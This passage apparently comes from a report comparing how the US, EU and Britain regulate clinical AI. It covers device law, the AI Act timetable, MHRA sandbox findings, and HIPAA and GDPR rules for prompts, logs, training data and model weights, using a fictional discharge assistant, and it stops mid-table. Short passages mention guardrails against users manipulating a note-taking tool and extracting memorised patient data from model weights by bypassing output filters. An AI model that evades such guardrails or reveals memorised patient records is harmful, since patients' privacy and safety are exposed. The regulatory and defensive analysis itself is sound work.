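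Limbic's Unpacked goes furthest. Medicare patients with depression can have scheduled 20-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with an AI voice agent, and can also call at other times. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, review sessions, receive safety alerts as they arise and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80. Software checks each message before it reaches the language model and each reply before the patient hears it.

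The FDA describes the pilot as one in which it agrees to hold back enforcement while a maker gathers evidence. Giese goes further, inferring from the pilot that the agency has agreed there is enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. The public record does not show what evidence the agency reviewed. The published study used volunteers in single sessions and measured the quality of the therapy, not whether anyone recovered from depression.

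The risk remains despite the exclusions, because a patient can become suicidal after enrolling. Limbic's detector for messages that suggest suicide or abuse scored 0.69 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Safety therefore depends heavily on the supervising clinicians and the other checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic expects the pilot data to help with FDA authorisation when the company decides to seek it.

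## European and British device rules and the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates clinical AI mainly through two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products with a medical purpose, and the AI Act adds duties for AI systems that count as high-risk. Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland) has no general AI law and regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. In both places, the fictional hospital's discharge assistant would probably stay outside device law as long as it only drafts summaries. A version that recommends treatment would be a device in both, but could face a full outside assessment in the EU and almost no outside assessment in Britain.

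### How the MDR treats software

The MDR, like US law, starts from the maker's stated purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) summarises the EU's guidance, last revised in June 2025, which sets out three criteria for software: whether it does more than store or transmit data, whether it is meant to benefit individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has held that software may be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses.

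Rule 11 of the MDR then sets the risk class. Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Makers of Class I software generally declare conformity themselves. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task) assesses the maker's evidence and quality system before the product can carry the CE mark.

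The difficult cases are tools whose makers say they only inform a doctor but which in practice steer the decision. Under what Khan and Saeed call the formalist reading, the maker's description determines whether a tool is regulated, so a maker can avoid regulation by calling a product advisory. They prefer a functional reading, which also considers how the software foreseeably influences decisions about an individual patient. A tool that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list could then count as a device, while a dashboard of total throughput would not. The functional reading is closer to how clinicians behave, but its limits are vague. A discharge summary uses one patient's data and influences that patient's doctor, so the same reasoning could cover a tool that most people would call administrative.

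### Which systems are high-risk under the AI Act

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by EU laws that the Act lists, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The MDR is one of those laws, so software that needs a notified body is high-risk, while Class I software that its maker self-declares generally is not. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, including systems that assess emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch.

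According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, under European Commission guidance a regulated product can be high-risk because of its realistic failures as well as its stated purpose. A cautious label therefore does not always keep a product out of the high-risk category. A generative device, for example, could realistically invent a diagnosis. The firm advises makers to consider guardrails against such failures.

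The main duties would apply to a discharge assistant that recommends treatment as follows.

| Duty | What the maker would do |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Keep a current list of hazards, such as a missed kidney result or doctors who accept drafts unread, and revise it throughout the product's life |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Document where training, validation and test data came from, whom they represent and what biases they contain |
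| Logging (Article 12) | Record model version, inputs, outputs, times and doctors' overrides |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a doctor understand, question, override or stop a recommendation |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test across hospitals, patient groups and ways of working, and protect against foreseeable attacks |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Follow real-world performance, incidents, results by patient group, drift and software updates |

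Much of what the AI Act requires extends work that device makers already do, and Article 8 lets a maker show compliance through the existing device assessment. Data governance is harder for a generative product, because the maker may be able to document only the data it used for fine-tuning. Logging is similarly limited, because a maker can record only the model version that its supplier discloses.

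### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the listed safety laws.

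Medical devices belong to the second group, so their date is 2 August 2028. The amended text of *Article 113* ties that date to Article 6(1) and Annex I, which lists the MDR. A dispatch tool under Annex III has the earlier date. The Act's general application date remains 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms.

Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when the duties start only if their design later changes significantly. Makers therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028 and then leave the design unchanged. That may not be possible if a supplier retires the underlying foundation model, since moving to a new one may well count as a significant change.

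The EU may also reduce these duties before they apply. A new Article 2(13), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on specific AI Act requirements where a listed product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, leaving makers a year to adjust.

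The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the MDR, COM(2025) 1023, would go further by making the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The law firm expects lawmakers to settle the overlap between the two regimes there. The proposal has not displaced current law, and Khan and Saeed's September 2026 analysis still applies the existing MDR. Makers preparing for August 2028 therefore have to plan for duties that could change.

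### Planned changes, unplanned changes and the supplier's model

Both the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act require a new assessment when a change is large enough, but they use different tests. The MDR relies on the maker's quality management system and the notified body's oversight. EU guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, covers only older certificates during the transition to the MDR, so it gives makers of newer devices little direct help.

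The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the intended purpose. A change falls outside the definition if the provider set it out in advance in the technical documentation. This resembles the American predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. Khan and Saeed cite a study that found limited use of PCCPs among machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024.

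Neither test works well when a supplier replaces the model, because both assume that the maker chooses a change and then assesses it. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general model a medical purpose becomes the provider of the high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The supplier must give the provider the information it needs. Khan and Saeed warn that suppliers outside the EU may not do so, and that the provider may have no way under the contract to make them. Khan and Saeed recommend making the documentation a condition of supply. A small device maker will struggle to impose that term on a large AI company, so it still needs to keep the model version fixed where it can and retest on its own cases.

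Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as substantial whenever it changes clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This protects patients but sets no minimum size for the change. Almost any new version will shift some recorded figure slightly, so a maker who followed the rule literally could need several new assessments a year.

### Two versions of the discharge assistant

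Khan and Saeed propose a framework for coordinating five EU regimes: the AI Act, the MDR, the parallel regulation on laboratory tests (IVDR), the GDPR and the European Health Data Space, a new system for access to health data. The framework has eight stages, from stating the intended purpose to controlling changes, and each produces a record that is used in the next. Device makers can add these records to files they already keep.

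For the version that only drafts, the first record would state that the tool summarises existing notes for a doctor to correct and sign. The second would list which laws apply. Without a medical purpose, the tool falls outside the MDR and the IVDR, and so outside the product route to high-risk status. The GDPR still applies because the tool processes health data. The Health Data Space matters only if the hospital obtains training data through it. The later stages concern high-risk systems, so after this point the hospital depends on its own checks at release and in use.

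Now suppose a company sells hospitals a version that also recommends changes to medicines, such as stopping a blood thinner. Because these recommendations inform treatment, the software is at least Class IIa. Wrongly stopping a blood thinner can lead to a fatal stroke, which is a good argument for Class III. In either class, a notified body has to assess the software, and the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. The MDR has separate conditions for devices that a hospital makes only for its own use.

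The third record in the framework covers the training data: where they came from, the legal basis for using them under the GDPR, and whether they suit the purpose under Article 10 of the AI Act. A data set can be lawful to obtain and use but still be unsuitable, for instance because it includes too few patients with kidney disease. Validation sets a baseline for performance. The next records cover doctors' oversight, the evidence for a single assessment under both laws, and monitoring in use.

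Khan and Saeed illustrate the last stage, change control, with a triage tool whose supplier retrains the foundation model. The same steps fit the treatment version. The company reruns its validation, checks patient subgroups and the most dangerous cases, and compares the results with the baseline. It tells the notified body and the hospitals, updates its risk assessment, and goes back to the last validated version until reassessment is complete. Going back is the fragile step, because it works only while the supplier still runs the old model. The framework is a legal construction that Khan and Saeed have illustrated with invented cases, and it is not yet known whether notified bodies would find its records useful.

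### The British line on drafting tools

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on 29 July 2026. The guidance covers tools that turn clinical conversations into notes and other documents. One example is a tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient record for a clinician to review and edit, without recommending anything new. The MHRA says this tool is not a device.

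Small differences in function or advertising can make a similar product a device. A summariser with an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a device, even with an on-screen disclaimer. A plain summariser advertised as guiding diagnosis is also a device, as is an agent that orders follow-up tests without a clinician's confirmation. An unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against such outputs.

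Britain departs most from the EU in its risk classes. Rule 10 of the British regulations puts software in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", for instance by giving decisive information for a diagnosis. Class IIa devices need review by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Rule 12 puts all other active devices in Class I. A tool that suggests diagnoses would therefore usually need outside review. But a tool that starts from an existing diagnosis and recommends stopping a blood thinner could, on a literal reading, be Class I, which a maker registers without outside certification. The EU might put the same product in Class III.

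### What the NHS asks of hospitals

The National Health Service adds its own requirements to device law. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face to face care* (January 2026) announced a national registry of 19 suppliers that certify their own compliance with standards on safety, technology and data protection. NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete, according to version 2 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. That version also said that generative summarising would probably make a product a device, and required at least Class I registration.

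The MHRA's guidance therefore relaxed the position, and the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objected. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of these products without training. Class I never involved an independent check before sale, so the change removes less oversight than it may seem to. But registration carried a duty to monitor the product after sale, and suppliers outside device law no longer have that duty under the device regulations.

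Version 2 still asks the hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and complete a data protection assessment. The hospital should also collect monitoring data separately from the supplier. A pilot may last up to four months and does not exempt anyone from the rules. On the day the MHRA published its guidance, the two bodies also wrote to NHS leaders. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asks boards to review any new function that might turn a product into a device. Contracts should give hospitals rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". For a tool outside device law, that clause may be the only way to demand evidence before a new model goes live.

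### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where developers and regulators try out the rules on actual products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products chosen from 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

TORTUS listens to consultations and writes notes with a language model. In its developer's own study, about 39% of real-world notes written without active guardrails showed signs of output beyond the intended purpose, compared with 20% of notes written with them. These are possible cases from one product, so they do not give a rate for note-taking tools in general. Even so, a fifth of notes is a lot for a product whose legal status depends on staying within its intended purpose.

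A guardrail against users who try to manipulate the tool greatly reduced out-of-scope output in simulated tests but had no significant effect in live use, where users were not trying to manipulate it. A control that finds and removes invented content worked in both settings.

The MHRA also concluded that human review should not count as a fixed safeguard. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop participants expected doctors to check less carefully as they came to trust such a tool. The participants suggested tracking how long doctors spend on a draft and how much they edit it. Both measures are indirect, since a quick approval may also mean the draft was good.

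The closest match to the fictional hospital is Safe Summarisation, NHS England's own tool for discharge summaries. Its team wrote a change plan that covers prompts, reference data, monitoring settings and the foundation model itself, with triggers, required evidence and a human sign-off for each kind of change. The team also uses the measures it monitors in daily use, such as the rate of invented content and the completeness of summaries, to decide whether a change can proceed. If the new version misses a threshold, the change stops. The team confirmed that an LLM judge is not enough on its own and that clinicians have to calibrate the automatic scores.

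The plan classifies a new foundation model as a major or minor change partly by whether it belongs to the same family as the old one. This rule is convenient but risky, since only the retest can show whether a change was minor. The Qwen upgrade described earlier stayed within one family, yet the new model got many judgments wrong that the old one had got right.

Britain had no legal provision for such plans during the trials. Draft regulations published in 2026 would create one, as Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* notes, but the MHRA's report says it would cover only products that need an approved body. That excludes Class I products, and a tool that only drafts discharge summaries is not a device under the July guidance. NHS England's team has therefore written a detailed plan that its own tool might never be legally able to use, though a hospital could still adopt the plan as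 a contract term or an internal approval step. The draft regulations would also rewrite the risk classes to include explicit rules for software, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, which could narrow the gap with the EU.

### The 2026 recommendations and the wider comparison

An independent commission that the MHRA set up in 2025 reported on 10 September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Its main proposal, described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates of learner drivers. A new model would start under close supervision and strict safeguards, and would gain fuller authorisation once it had been shown to be safe in real-world use. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public information on the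 safety of each device and stronger powers for the MHRA.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports further proposals directly relevant to generative tools. The commission thinks some products now self-declared as Class I may need more oversight before use. It wants a way to authorise changes in advance, fines for makers who break the rules, and contracts that divide responsibility so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Staged authorisation, like the FDA's TEMPO pilot, lets evidence accumulate during supervised use, and both depend on hospitals and regulators having the staff to supervise. The government has promised a response, and the existing British rules apply until it legislates.

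| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only drafts discharge summaries | Probably not a device | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Tool that recommends stopping a medicine | Class IIa to III | Device, possibly Class I | Device unless it meets the four conditions for excluded decision support |
| Outside review before sale | Notified body, from Class IIa | Approved body, from Class IIa | FDA, for most devices above low risk |
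| Changes planned in advance | In the AI Act, with device duties from August 2028 | In draft regulations, for products that need an approved body | PCCP, in force |
| Supplier replaces the model | Maker assesses the change under both laws and involves the notified body | Maker judges whether the change is significant, often case by case with its approved body | Maker judges whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

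## Health-data law for prompts, records, training sets and model weights

A discharge assistant that only drafts summaries will probably fall outside device law in the United States and Europe. Health-data law still applies to it, because that law depends on the information a system handles, whatever purpose the maker states. In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule and Security Rule bind health plans, clearinghouses and most care providers ("covered entities"), along with the suppliers that handle patient data for them. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all personal data and sets stricter conditions for health data. Britain has its own GDPR with largely the same structure.

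Suppose the fictional hospital's next patient is a 91-year-old woman, for decades the only vet in her town, who was admitted on 3 March 2026 with failing kidneys. The assistant fetches her notes, sends them to a supplier's model for a summary and logs the request. A year later, the hospital may use that summary to train the next version. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that each such change in the data's state raises new questions about legal basis and retention. The hospital therefore cannot rely on permission for one step to cover the next.

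### Sending her notes to the supplier

HIPAA protects identifiable health information, known as protected health information (PHI). The eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations*, the current text of the federal rule, lets a hospital use PHI for its own treatment, payment and health care operations and choose whether to ask for consent. Operations include quality improvement and the general running of the organisation. Drafting the vet's summary for her own doctor is part of her treatment, so the hospital does not need her consent.

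A supplier that receives patient notes becomes a "business associate", and the hospital must have a business associate agreement with it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.504 Uses and disclosures* (2018), the agreement must state what the supplier may do with the information and require safeguards, breach reports and the same restrictions on every subcontractor. The subcontractor term matters because the company selling the assistant often runs it on another company's foundation model, so the chain of agreements must extend to whoever processes the prompt. When a doctor pastes the notes into a public chatbot, no such agreements cover the disclosure. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to keep protected health information out of public AI tools.

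Under the GDPR the hospital is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is normally a "processor", which acts on the hospital's instructions under a written contract. The hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a public hospital's task in the public interest, and an exception to Article 9's ban on using health data. Article 9(2)(h) provides an exception for care by professionals who owe a duty of secrecy, so a European hospital does not necessarily need consent for the draft either.

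The hospital must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to create a high risk, and Article 35 requires one for large-scale use of health data. The assessment describes the purpose, the need for the data, the risks and the safeguards. The hospital must review it when the risk changes, which gives it a legal reason to revisit the assessment when a supplier replaces a model or starts storing prompts in a new place.

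### How much of her record the software may fetch

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires reasonable steps to limit protected health information to what a purpose needs. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that the rule does not apply to disclosures to a care provider, or requests by one, for treatment. It still applies to use inside the hospital, including for treatment, so the common shorthand "treatment is exempt" is too broad. Hospital policies must identify who needs access and to which kinds of information. A hospital may give treating staff the whole record, but its policy must state this explicitly and justify it.

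The exception applies less clearly to the prompt. Read literally, it covers disclosures to providers, and a software company is not one. A hospital could argue that the exception still applies because the supplier is only an instrument of the treating doctor. Designing for the literal reading is safer, and it adds little work because HHS lets hospitals handle routine disclosures through a standard protocol without reviewing each one. A fixed rule that fetches five named documents for every discharge fits that description well.

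An agent that decides for itself to search the vet's psychiatric notes from 1998 is hard to describe as following a protocol, and HHS requires individual review of non-routine disclosures against set criteria. The hospital can bring the agent under a protocol by fixing in advance which sources it may query for each task. The hospital has to assign access rights anyway, because the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* limits access to people and software programs that have been granted those rights.

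The GDPR's data-minimisation principle has no exception for treatment, so personal data used in care must be adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Because the data must be adequate, retrieving too little can also breach the principle. For example, a search that leaves out yesterday's kidney result to protect privacy would breach it as well as endanger the patient.

### Logs, and the case for keeping less

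HIPAA's audit controls standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic PHI. It does not list the fields to record or require logging the full text of each prompt. On a plain reading, a log of the time, user, patient, documents fetched and model version would meet the standard.

An investigator will want the full prompt and draft, because if the summary leaves out the vet's new kidney medicine, nothing else shows whether the search missed the prescription or the model failed to use it. But a full log is a second copy of her record, which a larger number of technical staff can usually access and which the hospital's ordinary deletion rules may not cover. The supplier may hold a third copy if it keeps prompts to detect abuse. The GDPR's storage-limitation principle prohibits keeping identifiable data longer than the purpose requires, but the EU AI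 Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

One legal position is that investigating errors is itself a legitimate purpose, so full logs are necessary and data minimisation permits them. The opposing position is that "necessary" means no less intrusive method would do, and that a hospital could store pointers to the documents instead of their text. But pointers don't let anyone reconstruct the original event with certainty, because the record may change and a generative model may give a different draft when someone reruns the request.

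A workable compromise is for the hospital to keep the draft, which nobody can regenerate, and pointers to the exact version of each input. It could keep full prompts for a short fixed period, and longer only for reported errors and a small random sample. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets that period, so the hospital has to choose one and record its reasons. HIPAA covers any PHI in the logs, and patients' GDPR rights apply to the logs too.

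The US logging rules are due for revision under an overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule that HHS proposed in January 2025. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that the proposal would require an inventory of technology assets and end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" safeguards. An organisation can currently replace an addressable safeguard, such as encryption, if it documents why the measure is not reasonable and adopts an equivalent where it can. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the target date moved from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) adds that the government's agenda now lists the proposal under "long-term actions". Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule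 Until 2027* (2026) notes that it may still go forward in some form. Until the rule changes, auditors have to apply the existing text, and a hospital does not break the law by failing to meet the proposal.

### Training on her notes under HIPAA

Fine-tuning the assistant on old notes does not benefit the patients in those notes, so the hospital cannot call it treatment. Its best legal basis is health care operations, since a better assistant improves the quality of the hospital's own service. The minimum-necessary rule then applies in full, so the hospital should be able to explain why it used 50,000 notes if 5,000 would have been enough.

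HIPAA's category of healthcare operations excludes work whose main aim is generalisable knowledge. Such work counts as research, for which the hospital normally needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board (an ethics committee) or privacy board. HHS explains that disclosing data to a researcher for research needs no business associate agreement, so an auditor who finds no agreement should look for the board's waiver documents before reporting a violation. Operations and research are hard to distinguish when a hospital improves its own tool and then publishes the method.

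A supplier has much less freedom to use PHI than a hospital does. The contract generally cannot authorise it to use PHI in ways that HIPAA would forbid the hospital. There are exceptions for the supplier's own "proper management and administration" and for combining several hospitals' data to analyse those hospitals' operations. The first exception permits use only "if necessary", and a company can manage itself without training a product on patients' notes, which weakens the argument that improving a model is part of managing the business. The second offers a better argument for training, but it would support a shared tool for those hospitals, not a general model for sale to everyone. Morgan Lewis advises against using PHI to train general-purpose models.

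Suppliers can avoid the dispute by removing identifiers from the data, because HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, but they may do so only if the business associate agreement allows it. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* warns that a commercial agreement may permit de-identification while the business associate agreement forbids it, in which case the business associate agreement usually governs.

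HHS describes two methods of de-identification. Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Expert Determination requires a person with suitable statistical experience to find, and document, that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying the patient is very small. The table shows how each method could apply to the vet's note.

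| Detail in the note | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination |
|---|---|---|
| Age 91 | "90 or older" | An age band the expert accepts |
| Admitted 3 March 2026 | "2026" | Possibly all her dates, shifted by the same number of days |
| Name of her town | Removed; the state can stay, and the first three digits of the ZIP code if that area has more than 20,000 people | A region large enough to hide her |
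| "The town's only vet" | Removed if it is a unique characteristic, or if the hospital knows it could identify her | Removed or generalised, depending on how rare the expert judges it |

Safe Harbor is easy to audit but a poor fit for discharge summaries, which depend on dates. A model trained on notes without days or months learns little about when a patient should repeat a blood test. Expert Determination keeps more of the sequence of events, but with generative models it can be unclear who the recipient is. If an expert assessed the risk for a dozen engineers and the hospital then releases the trained model to thousands of users, the assessment no longer covers everyone who could extract patient information from the model. HHS acknowledges that the risk of identification under either method is "not zero".

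### Training on her notes under the GDPR

The GDPR's purpose-limitation principle requires personal data to be collected for a specific purpose and bars later uses incompatible with it. The hospital collected the notes to care for the vet, so to reuse them for training it has to show that training is a compatible purpose, obtain consent or rely on a specific law. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible if the hospital applies safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with a code and keeps the key separate.

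A new use of health data that is compatible with the original purpose still needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The exceptions for research and for managing health services both depend on EU or national law, so whether they apply can differ between Germany and Spain. A company's "legitimate interest" under Article 6 is never enough on its own for health data.

HIPAA and the GDPR also differ on which data is safe to share. The GDPR has no list like Safe Harbor. It treats a note as personal data if anyone could identify the patient by means "reasonably likely" to be used, so a note that passes Safe Harbor can still be personal data. HIPAA lets a hospital share notes as de-identified data while keeping a code to re-identify them. Under European law, those notes would still be personal data when the hospital holds them.

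### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, entered into force on 26 March 2025. It will create a separate route for "secondary use", meaning the use of health records for purposes other than the patient's care. The rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and from 26 March 2031 for some others, such as genetic data. Until the rules apply, a company that wants a European hospital's notes relies on the GDPR and national law.

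From 2029 a company could apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Permitted purposes include research and development to train and test algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices. Advertising and decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums, are forbidden. The body would supply anonymised data by default, and pseudonymised data only if the applicant shows that anonymised data would not be sufficient. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, subject to limited national exceptions.

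The company would have to work inside a secure processing environment, from which it can download only non-personal data. This rule could decide whether the scheme is useful for generative models. A developer could fine-tune a model inside the environment, but to take the weights out it would have to show that they contain no personal data. The regulation does not specify whether model weights contain personal data.

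### Whether the weights contain her data

A weights file holds only numbers, so nobody can open it and read the vet's discharge summary. But a model can memorise training records and later reveal them (a later section gives measurements of this). The legal question is how far that possibility makes the weights information about her.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and patients can exercise their rights over prompts and outputs but not over the model. A hospital could then share a model more freely than the notes used to train it. But for a patient whose summary the model can reproduce on request, the model differs little from a compressed copy of that summary, even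 if it stores only fragments.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected any blanket answer in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considered that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. To count a model as anonymous, an authority should find that two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the training data, taking account of all the means reasonably likely to be used:

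- that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model;
- that somebody could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

A model built to supply personal data about the people whose data it was trained on can never qualify as anonymous. The data protection authority decides case by case for all other models, and by default it should expect to need a thorough evaluation.

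The assessment depends partly on who can access the model. The EDPB distinguishes a public model, which unknown people can use with unknown methods, from an internal one that only employees can use. The hospital's fine-tuned assistant is easier to defend while it stays on the ward. If the hospital publishes the weights, its earlier assessment loses much of its value, and anyone with the file can bypass the output filters that blocked the vet's details on the ward.

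The EDPB lists evidence that authorities may consider, including how the developer chose and filtered its sources, code reviews, impact assessments and the results of attacks on the model. Authorities may also consider whether the developer used privacy-preserving training such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit the effect of any one record. A developer that cannot document effective measures may breach the GDPR's accountability principle, even if its model does not leak data.

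There is no equivalent opinion under HIPAA. In the preamble to its 2025 Security Rule proposal, HHS stated that PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data is protected when a regulated organisation maintains it for its health care functions. PHI inside a model would therefore keep its protection, but the statement leaves open when a model contains PHI. A reasonable approach is to apply the de-identification test and assess whether the weights offer a reasonable basis for identifying a patient. A hospital that trains on properly de-identified notes has a good argument that they do not, while one that trains on raw notes should treat the weights as PHI until it has evidence otherwise.

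If a hospital deploys a foundation model that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the hospital, as the new controller, to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully, for instance by checking the data sources and any ruling by a court or authority. The assessment should be more thorough when the risk is higher. If the developer broke the law in training but then made the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later operation. Developers therefore benefit greatly from anonymity, which is a good reason to examine their claims of it closely.

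### The dispute over the definition of personal data

Since the EDPB's opinion, the EU's Court of Justice has given more weight to who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P, September 2025), an EU banking body had passed coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the body with the key and anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

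Under the ruling, the assistant's weights might be personal data for the hospital, which has the patient list, but not for a supplier without it. This would help the supplier less than it seems, because someone who extracts "91-year-old retired vet, kidney failure" and the name of a small town needs only a search engine to identify the patient.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a holder-based test to the GDPR, in a data proposal separate from the AI omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion in February 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2026). The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member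 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The member states agreed with the critics and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position adds wording on pseudonymisation, and White reports that it would also allow the use of sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. According to a Council working paper, a new Article 29a would move the "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's recitals, which only guide interpretation, into its binding text. Under the article, the EDPB would also be asked for an opinion on pseudonymisation.

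Critics attack the compromise from both sides. Truth on the Market, a policy blog that favoured the Commission's text, complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that a May draft had already deleted three of that text's four main GDPR reforms. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), objects that the member states are opening personal data to AI training. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament settles its position. For now the existing definition applies, as the court has interpreted it, and a hospital should not base a training project on an exception that the EU has yet to adopt.

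### What erasure means after training

Suppose the vet learns that the hospital trained on her notes and asks it to delete them. The GDPR gives her a right to erasure, with exceptions for legal duties, public health and research that deletion would seriously impair. National law will usually require the hospital to keep her medical record, but the hospital can remove her data from the training set, and from the logs if they are searchable by patient.

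Removing her data from the model is the difficult part. Retraining from the original foundation model without her notes gives the clearest result, but it takes time and money, and the hospital would have to validate the new model. "Unlearning" methods adjust the existing weights to reduce the influence of chosen records, but it is difficult to show that the influence is gone. An output filter blocks her details from the model's responses but does not remove them from the weights.

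Under Hamburg's view, the hospital owes the patient nothing with respect to the weights. Under the EDPB's view, the GDPR applies to the model unless it is anonymous, and an authority could order the model deleted in a serious case. Requiring a full retraining for every request would be disproportionate for most hospitals. A more reasonable policy is to remove her notes from the data at once, leave them out of the next scheduled training run, and retrain early if tests show that the current model can reveal her details. This works only if the hospital has kept a list of the records in each training run, which is another reason to keep some logs.

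HIPAA gives patients a right to request corrections to their records but no general right to have them erased. The supplier has to incorporate any amendment into the PHI it holds. If a model was trained on a record that wrongly listed a penicillin allergy, correcting the record does not change the model's weights.

HIPAA's main deletion duty applies at the end of a supplier's contract, when the supplier must return or destroy all PHI if feasible. Otherwise, it must keep protecting the information and use it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. A supplier could argue that removing notes from trained weights is infeasible, but under the text of the rule it could not then keep selling the model. Foley & Lardner warns that many AI contracts have no terms for what happens to the patient data, the trained model or its outputs once the agreement ends. Before training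 starts, the hospital should settle who owns the fine-tuned weights and who deletes them.

### What an auditor can check

Contracts and logs settle many of these duties, but they cannot show what a model retains.

| Duty | Contract or other document | Log or record | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
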